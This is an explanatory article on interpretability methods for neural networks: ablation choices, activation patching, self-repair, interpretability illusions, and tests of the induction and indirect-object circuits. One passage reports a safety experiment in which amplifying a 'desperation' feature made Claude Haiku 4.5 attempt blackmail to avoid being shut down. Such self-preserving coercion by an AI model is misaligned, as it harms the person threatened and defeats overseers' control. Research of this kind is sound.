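For the tester with the digit 7, the same language model with other digits is a better null model than a network with random weights, which can't answer questions at all. If a 4 or a 9 shifts the answers as much as a 7 does, the effect isn't specific to 7. Researchers who propose a circuit can similarly compare it with random circuits of the same size.

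*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artefacts "a low bar". To claim that training built a mechanism, a researcher needs a result that beats the matching null model, but that rules out only one alternative. The pneumonia network from the X-ray study would easily beat a network with random weights, even though it relies partly on which hospital took the picture. The probes for latitude and longitude show that Pythia's trained layers contain more geographic information than random ones, but not that the model uses it to answer a question about Paris. Only an intervention on the activations could show that, although some intervention methods can also produce explanations for random networks.

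## What does switching off part of a network show?

Intervening on a network's activations is in some ways easier than running an experiment in biology. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers know every connection in a network, can set any internal value and can read all the others. The harder parts are choosing a replacement value and interpreting the result when the rest of the network reacts.

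### Choosing a replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure a part's importance by how much worse the network does without it. Let M(x) be the network's output on input x, and M(x, a) its output when the researcher fixes the part's value at a. The ablation loss gap is

Δ = E[L(M(x, a), M(x))] − E[L(M(x), M(x))],

where E is the average over the inputs of a task, and L is a loss that measures how far the first output is from the second. The result depends heavily on the choice of a.

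| Type of ablation | Replacement for the part's value |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The part's average value over the task |
| Resampling | Its value on another input, picked at random |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input that lacks only the relevant detail |
| Optimal | The constant that makes Δ as small as possible |

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds the optimal constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it in small steps that lower the loss.

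Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the network needs. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures what the part contributes. Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing, because no replacement that ignores the input can have a smaller gap. A random replacement can't have a smaller gap than the best constant it might take, because its gap is an average over those constants.

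Li and Janson compared the methods on a much-studied task, indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". For the median part, the gap under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of the gap under resampling and 33.0 per cent of the gap under mean ablation. Most of the damage that the usual methods measured was therefore spoofing.

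Resampling gave a poor result, although *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument in its favour that zeros and means take a network too far from activations that could really occur. A resampled value is realistic on its own, but it can still contradict the rest of the network, for example by signalling "Tom" when every other part signals "Mary".

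Zero ablation and mean ablation can give opposite results. Suppose part A of a model outputs 5 on every question, while part B outputs +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". The model computes A + B − 5 and says "yes" if the result is positive. Zero ablation replaces A's output with 0, which leaves B − 5. That is always −4 or −6, so the model says "no" to everything and A looks vital. Mean ablation replaces A's output with its average, which is already 5, so nothing changes and A looks irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the model needs the constant but A carries no information about the question.

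Mean ablation can also mislead if the tester averages only over questions that contain a 7. The average activation of the digit neurons then still signals a 7, so the ablation removes almost none of that information. She needs to average over questions with and without the digit.

### Breaking a good run and repairing a bad one

Activation patching can run in two directions. Suppose the model says "yes" to "Question 7: is Lisbon in Spain?" and "no" to "Question 8: is Lisbon in Spain?" In noising, the tester copies an activation from the second run into the first and checks whether this breaks the behaviour, making the "yes" disappear. In denoising, she copies an activation from the first run into the second and checks whether this restores the behaviour, making a "yes" appear.

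*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why the two directions can give different results. Suppose parts A and B each output 1 when the question contains a 7 and 0 otherwise. A third part, C, can add 4 points to the score of "yes". In an OR circuit, C adds them if at least one of A and B outputs 1, and in an AND circuit, only if both do. The table shows how many points C adds after each patch.

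| Parts patched | OR, breaking | OR, repairing | AND, breaking | AND, repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A alone | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the OR circuit, breaking A or B alone leaves the behaviour intact, so each part looks irrelevant, but breaking both destroys it. Repairing either part restores the behaviour, so a tester who repairs one part at a time finds both. In the AND circuit, the tester has to break parts to find them, because repairing only one doesn't restore the behaviour.

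Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination, because each cause is sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that overdetermination is very common in neural networks, where a layer contains many neurons with similar effects. As evidence, it notes that engineers can remove many of a model's weights with little loss of performance. It also describes a related case, preemption, in which a second cause would have acted if the first had not.

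### Direct and indirect effects

To study preemption, we need to separate what a part does itself from how later parts respond. Let z be the part's ordinary value and z′ its replacement. Let m be the ordinary values of the later parts, and m′ the values they take after the change. If Y is the score of an answer, then:

- Total effect = Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m)
- Direct effect = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)
- Indirect effect = Y(z, m′) − Y(z, m)

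An ordinary ablation measures the total effect of switching off a part. To measure the direct effect, the researcher switches off the part but holds all the later parts at their normal values. To measure the indirect effect, she leaves the part on and gives the later parts the values they would take after the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny circuits. In the first, a part adds 1 to the score, and a backup adds 1 only if that part stops working. Ablating the part has a direct effect of −1, an indirect effect of +1 and a total effect of 0. In the second, a part adds 1 and a later part, the eraser, subtracts whatever the first part added. Ablating the first part has the same three effects, but the intact circuit scores 0 instead of 1. A total effect of zero can therefore occur when a part produces the whole score or when a later part cancels its contribution.

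### Networks that compensate

Early ablation studies measured how much networks depend on individual neurons or directions. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that networks that had memorised their training data depended more on single directions than networks that generalised well. It also found that a neuron's selectivity for one class of image was a poor predictor of its importance.

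McGrath and colleagues showed that a layer's importance is hard to measure in language models. They ablated each layer of a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect on the output, because removing it can also disrupt later layers. For most layers, the total effect was smaller. When they removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Later MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less.

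These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in the size of the response. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. Dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

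Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and measured the effect on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 points and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score rose when they removed a helpful head.

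Part of the cause is LayerNorm, a step in which a transformer divides its activations by a measure of their overall size before computing its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining activations grow. Suppose the correct word scores 10, the head supplies 0.5 of this, and the remaining activations grow by 2 per cent. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

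Another part of this compensation comes from a small number of erasing neurons. If a head adds 1 point and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers do similar work on a shared guess, so a later head can do a task that an earlier one didn't. Some heads fit this hypothesis, but others that do basic tasks, such as tracking the previous word, don't seem to have replacements.

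### Do backups switch on?

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect objects. Three "name-mover" heads in this circuit copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three only lowers the correct name's lead over the other name from 2.57 to 2.29 points, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

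Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part on every measure of single parts in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. It identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed the main heads, called name movers, and froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their ordinary outputs, the correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90 points, so these heads were compensating for the removal.

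The method depends on knowing which main heads to remove. The evidence for it is also weaker outside this circuit. The method's ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests involving four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.123.

Two studies tested whether a network compensates for any large disturbance, whatever the missing part did. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, and the AUC for finding the backups fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) replaced the effect of removing a block of layers in an image model with a disturbance of the same size that was unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content and not on the size of the disturbance.

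It is less clear that backups wait for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts respond all the time, and that ablation merely makes the response visible. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each one, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it on a scale λ. The core's ordinary value is λ = 1, its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer is λ = −1, and the midpoint is 0. They then fitted the contribution of each later part r with a straight line,

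E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

As the core's signal weakens, the contribution of a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise suddenly, while that of a part that always responds to the core should change steadily. Of 81 parts, 68 had a reliable slope, and for 52 of these the contribution grew as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 parts counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

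The scale also shows that an ordinary ablation, which sets a neuron to 0, can have opposite effects on two halves of one dataset. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 5. Setting the neuron to 0 makes its signal five times as strong instead of removing it. This reverses the signal for the true statement (λ = −5) but keeps its original direction for the false one (λ = +5).

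Ahmad and colleagues tested only one type of question outside the indirect-object task, and their straight line holds only between λ = −1 and 1. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. This is compatible with the figures from Gong and colleagues, where the eight backups already contributed 0.57 points before anyone removed the name movers, so "dormant" is too strong a word, at least for this circuit.

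Layers also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. Doubling the earlier layer's contribution strengthened this effect. The effect was absent early in training and appeared later. It doesn't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks this effect.

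### Patching along a dormant path

Compensation makes important parts look unimportant. Patching can also make an unimportant part look important, if the researcher patches a single direction in the space of activations instead of a whole part. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden units. It receives a number x, sets the units to h = (x, 0, x) and outputs

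y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3,

which always equals x. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. Only the third carries the signal.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1, where h = (1, 0, 1), and patches in activations from x = 5, where h = (5, 0, 5). She patches only along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the two activations is (4, 0, 4), and its component along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding this component to the original activations gives h = (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the network's output for x = 5, as if v stored the input, although neither of the first two units carries any signal to the output in an ordinary run. The first unit, which is disconnected from the output, differs by 4 between the two runs,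 and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which is normally dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They looked for a direction that encodes whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction until patching it changes the output as intended. They searched an MLP layer that earlier researchers had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The first three rows below show how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the wrong name leads on average.

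| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Answers changed by the DAS direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects, as we would expect if the direction really carries the information. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a component that can't influence the output on its own, and patching the whole layer slightly favors the correct name. Such components are easy to find because at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

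Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real representations will often overlap with disconnected directions, so the test can reject good explanations. Their example is the third unit of the small network, which clearly carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 per cent of the original effect.

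This result depends on leaving the vector at its shorter length. If we rescale it to length one, as the formula for patching along a direction assumes, the output becomes 5 and the third unit passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because the network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and both vectors reduce to it. The small network shows how a patch can use a dormant path, but it is too simple to show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones.

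Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are more practical. They regard a direction that changes 4 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that the correct name can lose half its lead without any answer changing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often combine several parts, so one that removes half the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. The two groups agree on the main measurements, as Wu and colleagues also found about 4 per cent for the MLP layer and about 70 per cent for the residual stream in their own experiments.

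The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a successful patch means. If a mechanism has to produce the behaviour in ordinary runs, the direction in the MLP layer isn't part of one, and the success with random weights strongly supports this. The patch does show that someone could control the network's output through that layer. The difference between producing a behaviour and providing a way to control it also helps explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

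### Active features that do not steer

A feature can be active on the right inputs and have a sensible description without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes preliminary work in which researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both responded to the word "green" and seemed to promote it. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change it.

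The first feature was linked to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second was linked to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The first experiment had shown only that the second feature didn't affect the answer to the question asked there.

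Anthropic then tested whether these connections help predict which feature will matter. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, each containing one effective feature, and asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank them. A score of 0 means that the model always ranked the effective feature first, and guessing would score 0.5 on average. Given only examples of text that activated each feature, the model scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature promoted improved the score to 0.446. Adding the later features instead gave 0.381, and using all three gave 0.355. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the results suggest that the usual descriptions of features are little help in predicting their effects.

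The difference can matter for safety. The researchers tested another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They amplified several features related to "desperation". One made the model attempt blackmail instead of refusing, and the others had no effect. Only the effective feature had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation, not just discussing it.

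Compensation may be another reason steering fails. Patrawala and colleagues note that earlier researchers sometimes had to amplify a feature to ten times its highest natural value. They suggest that smaller changes may fail because the next layer cancels them, but they haven't tested this.

### What the tester can conclude

Suppose the tester replaces the activations of her supposed digit neurons with their mean, and the model no longer always says "yes" to questions with a 7. This shows that the habit depends on those neurons for these questions and with this replacement. To rule out spoofing, she should also try resampling or optimal ablation. She should check that an equally large disturbance elsewhere in the same layer leaves the habit intact, and that questions without a 7 get the same answers as before. Even then, she has shown only that the neurons are necessary. They might supply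 a signal that the path needs but that is unrelated to the digit. She would have much better evidence that they carry the digit signal if patching their activations from a question with a 7 into one without a 7 produced a "yes".

If the ablation changes nothing, she can conclude that the model can keep up the habit without those neurons when everything else is free to respond, but not that the neurons play no part in it. Freezing the later parts would reveal any direct effect that compensation had hidden, and repairing a run without a 7 could show that the neurons are one half of an OR circuit. She could also ablate them together with likely backups, though the number of combinations grows quickly. Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about searching by ablation, because self-repair is usually incomplete and a few parts matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones tend to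 stand out. But a search that removes one part at a time would still miss a part with a perfect backup.

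## When does a circuit explain a behaviour?

Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on certain parts, but not how those parts work together. A researcher who proposes a circuit also claims that these parts, connected in a particular way, produce the behaviour and that the rest of the network adds little. Researchers have studied two circuits in language models especially closely. One repeats earlier text, and the other identifies which of two people received something.

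### Induction heads

Suppose a text mentions "Vernon Dursley" and later "Petunia Durs". Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the next token here should be "ley". A model can find it by checking what followed "Durs" the first time. Two attention heads in different layers do this together:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "ley" now carries a mark that "Durs" came just before.
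2. At the second "Durs", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that mark, finds "ley" and raises its score.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and it must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). They test for both on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the model can't rely on memorised phrases.

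"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" claims that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. The researchers measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. They followed 34 models through training and carried out more than 50,000 ablations. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement also shifted to that point. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

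Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLPs. For large models, they rate it as medium and correlational, because two things that appear together in training may have a common cause.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the ablation in newer models, using a task where they had to learn the structure of made-up token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little or no effect, so the number of heads removed does not explain the damage. But the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, so some of the damage could be spoofing. Made-up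 sequences are also a narrower test than ordinary text.

There is also some theory about why training builds this circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer and proved that its weights stay within a 19-dimensional space during training. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head, and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the length of the text. Such an account is good evidence against coincidence because it derives the mechanism from the task and the training procedure.

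### The indirect-object circuit

The second circuit performs the indirect-object task from the previous section, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-2 Small does this with a rule a person could follow: find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name an average of 3.56 points above the other and ranked it higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

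The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the signal travelling from one part of the network to another and leaves the sending part's other effects unchanged. They took the replacement signals from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. The circuit they found consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups.

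| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Pass on the same position, using the mark left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
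| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Do more of the copying when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested many of these roles separately. They calculated from the weights what each name mover head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also patched the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, which then attended more to the first "John".

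That signal could carry the word "John" or its position in the sentence. To find out which mattered more, the researchers took the duplicate-token and induction heads, where the signal originates, and replaced their outputs with outputs from other sentences. They compared the drop in the correct name's lead with the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the position caused at least 88 per cent of that drop, while changing only the name caused less than 8 per cent. The induction heads in this circuit therefore supply a position instead of copying the next word, the job they are named after. Labelling them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens would have misidentified their role here.

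If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when a passage repeats both names. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as one saying that her day went well, before John hands over the milk. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for ordinary sentences and 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. Even so, they derived the prediction from the proposed mechanism, and it could have failed.

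The account covers only the attention heads. The researchers left every MLP layer running, and the model could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues introduced three criteria for judging the circuit as a whole. Let M be the full network and C the circuit. They run the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's mean output. F is the average lead of the correct name, and A∖B means A without the parts in B.

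- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of parts in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every part v in the circuit, there is some set K for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

The OR circuit from the discussion of patching shows why faithfulness is not enough. Either of two parts, A and B, can add the same 4 points. A circuit that contains only A scores 4, the same as the full network, so it is perfectly faithful. But if we remove A from both, the circuit scores 0 and the network still scores 4, so the circuit is incomplete. The example also shows why minimality needs the set K, because in a circuit with both parts, removing A changes the score only after B has been removed.

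For the indirect-object circuit, the gap between F(M) and F(C) was 0.46 points, or 13 per cent of the full lead, so researchers usually describe it as 87 per cent faithful. Every part passed the minimality test, though some changed the lead by only about 1 per cent. The circuit did worst on completeness, which nobody can test for every K because 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps, but a greedy search, which built K one part at a time to maximise the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09 points, or 87 per cent of the full lead. The researchers could not interpret most of the sets it found, which mixed heads from several groups.

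A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit, even though it left out heads that affect the answer. Removing whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

A circuit can even score far above 100 per cent. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70M reads ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". "The bill" may be what the politician signed, or it may begin a new clause ("the bill was…"). They measured faithfulness as the average of

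(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the scores of the two readings and ∅ is the network with all its SAE features ablated. One circuit of 65 features scored 3.48, or 348 per cent. The likely reason is that the circuit left out many features that favour the other reading. If some features add 10 points and others subtract 8, the full network scores 2. A circuit with all the first kind but only 3 points' worth of the second scores 7, which is 350 per cent.

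Errors of this sort can also cancel out, so a circuit may score 100 per cent because it leaves out equal amounts on both sides. Hanna and Mueller do not claim to have the whole mechanism, and estimate that a score near 1 would take many hundreds of features. The features they found do affect the model's behaviour, since adjusting a few of them reversed its preferred reading on a set of almost 8,000 sentences, and adjusting random features did not.

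### Testing what each part computes

These three criteria test which parts belong in a circuit, but not the description of what each part does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests that description with an experiment. The researcher draws a graph of the network's calculation and a simpler graph of the proposed explanation, then matches the steps of the explanation to parts of the network's calculation. A program then makes every activation swap that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

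In one example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of them is. The third number and part C are supposed to be irrelevant. This permits two kinds of swap:

- A part may take its activation from any input on which its supposed answer is the same. On (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3 both times, so A's activations should be interchangeable.
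- Anything supposedly irrelevant may come from a random input. This includes the whole of C, and also any influence of the second and third numbers on A.

The program makes these swaps all at once, working back from the output, and repeats this for many inputs. If performance falls, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a very small model, with two layers and no MLPs. A simple hypothesis, similar to the two steps described earlier, explained 35 per cent of the loss, on a scale where 100 per cent means that the swaps did no harm. A somewhat more general hypothesis explained 89 per cent. The simple hypothesis was right in outline but missed most of what the heads contributed.

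Redwood Research notes that a good result does not rule out every wrong hypothesis, because the method tests only whether the explanation groups inputs correctly. For example, if A checks whether the first number is above 3, the hypothesis that it checks whether the number is 3 or below permits exactly the same swaps. A vague hypothesis is also more likely to pass than a precise one, because it permits fewer swaps. Researchers therefore need to report how specific the hypothesis was as well as how much performance survived.

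### Six circuits under statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) is the fullest statistical test of published circuits. It covers six circuits. Two are synthetic, made by compiling a short human-written program into a transformer's weights, so the true circuit was known. The other four are the induction and indirect-object circuits, a docstring circuit that predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code, and a greater-than circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

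Each circuit faced three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full network as the reverse. The researchers allowed anything between 40 and 60 per cent.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full network's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To see what an irrelevant connection looks like, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those. They used a Bonferroni correction because they tested many connections.

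| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits show that a correct circuit can pass. A failure is harder to interpret, because the equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the network but not by how much. A circuit that scored slightly below the network on every example would fail completely. A pass on the first two tests may only reflect too little data, because a circuit passes whenever the researchers find no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real departure. The induction and docstring circuits also had the advantage of being small circuits from toy transformers, while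 the two that failed every test came from GPT-2 Small.

The minimality failures are the easiest to act on. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about 50 per cent of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

The circuits did much better against random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the network's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30 per cent. A large random circuit may happen to contain the proposed circuit. If the proposal is right, a random circuit should match the proposed circuit's faithfulness only when it contains that circuit. The induction circuit fitted this prediction better than the docstring circuit.

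Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. But when the researchers used values from a matched input as replacements, for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the entire network did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

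Automatic methods now find circuits in seconds. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, report that their method recovers the heads in three hand-found circuits (indirect object, greater-than and docstring) with an average AUC of 0.97. Their circuits were more faithful than random circuits of up to 60 per cent of the network's size. This agreement is useful evidence that the method detects the same heads as people do, but weaker evidence that the hand-found circuits are right, since two of the three failed every strict test.

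### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Most automatic methods search for circuits with high faithfulness, so an unreliable score would lead even a perfect search astray. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often it does. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size on two measures. The faithfulness score F was higher the closer the circuit's output probabilities were to the network's. The behavioural score Q was the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the network (or, for the greater-than task, a valid year). A pair is misranked if

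Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B),

so that the circuit W, which behaves worse, gets the higher faithfulness score.

The researchers ran four discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models, including the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. With resampling as the replacement, faithfulness misranked 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of the pairs, depending on the method. The average loss was small, at 0.9 to 2 percentage points of Q. The test used 100 prompts with three replacements each, so one point is about three answers in 300. Many of the misranked pairs were therefore circuits of nearly equal quality.

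Zero ablation caused larger errors. Geng and colleagues also made their own pairs of circuits by swapping connections in and out of published ones, so that the comparison didn't depend on the discovery method. On the greater-than task, resampling misranked 4.4 per cent of these pairs and zero ablation misranked 53.4 per cent. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the circuit it favoured was worse by 25.5 points on average.

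The researchers attribute much of this to context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still receive signals from parts outside it, and the replacements change those signals. For example, if a head in the circuit depends on a constant from outside, zero ablation makes the head fail, and a rival circuit that doesn't depend on the constant then looks more faithful.

To test this, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and restored some of the network's own signals on connections outside the circuits. With up to 50 attempts per case, they found restorations that reversed the ranking in 96 cases, and each of these also worked on new prompts. Restoring most of the signals makes both circuits resemble the full network, so a reversal is less surprising. Small restorations are more convincing, and in 60 cases restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections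 was enough.

This is good evidence that replacements distort the ranking, but Q is not a neutral standard, because it also comes from running the circuit with resampled signals. The "better" circuit is therefore better in one artificial setting. The two scores also measure different things, since whether a change in probabilities flips the answer depends on how close the answer was as well as on the size of the change.

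Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same circuit. The published docstring circuit passed the minimality test, which checks for superfluous parts but not missing ones, yet it matched the network's answers on only 34 per cent of new prompts in this study. The indirect-object circuit failed all three strict tests but matched the network's answers on 99 per cent of them.

### Connections that no task required

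Researchers would like to skip some of these experiments and read circuits directly from the weights. Superposition makes this risky because it creates connections that serve no purpose, which are the clearest examples of accidents in the weights.

Suppose a network has to store three features in two dimensions. The best it can do is to point them in directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

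Any two of these have a dot product of −0.5. If the columns of a matrix W are these directions, the network stores an input x as Wx and reads it back as WᵀWx, where

WᵀW =
| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1** | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Feature 2** | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Feature 3** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

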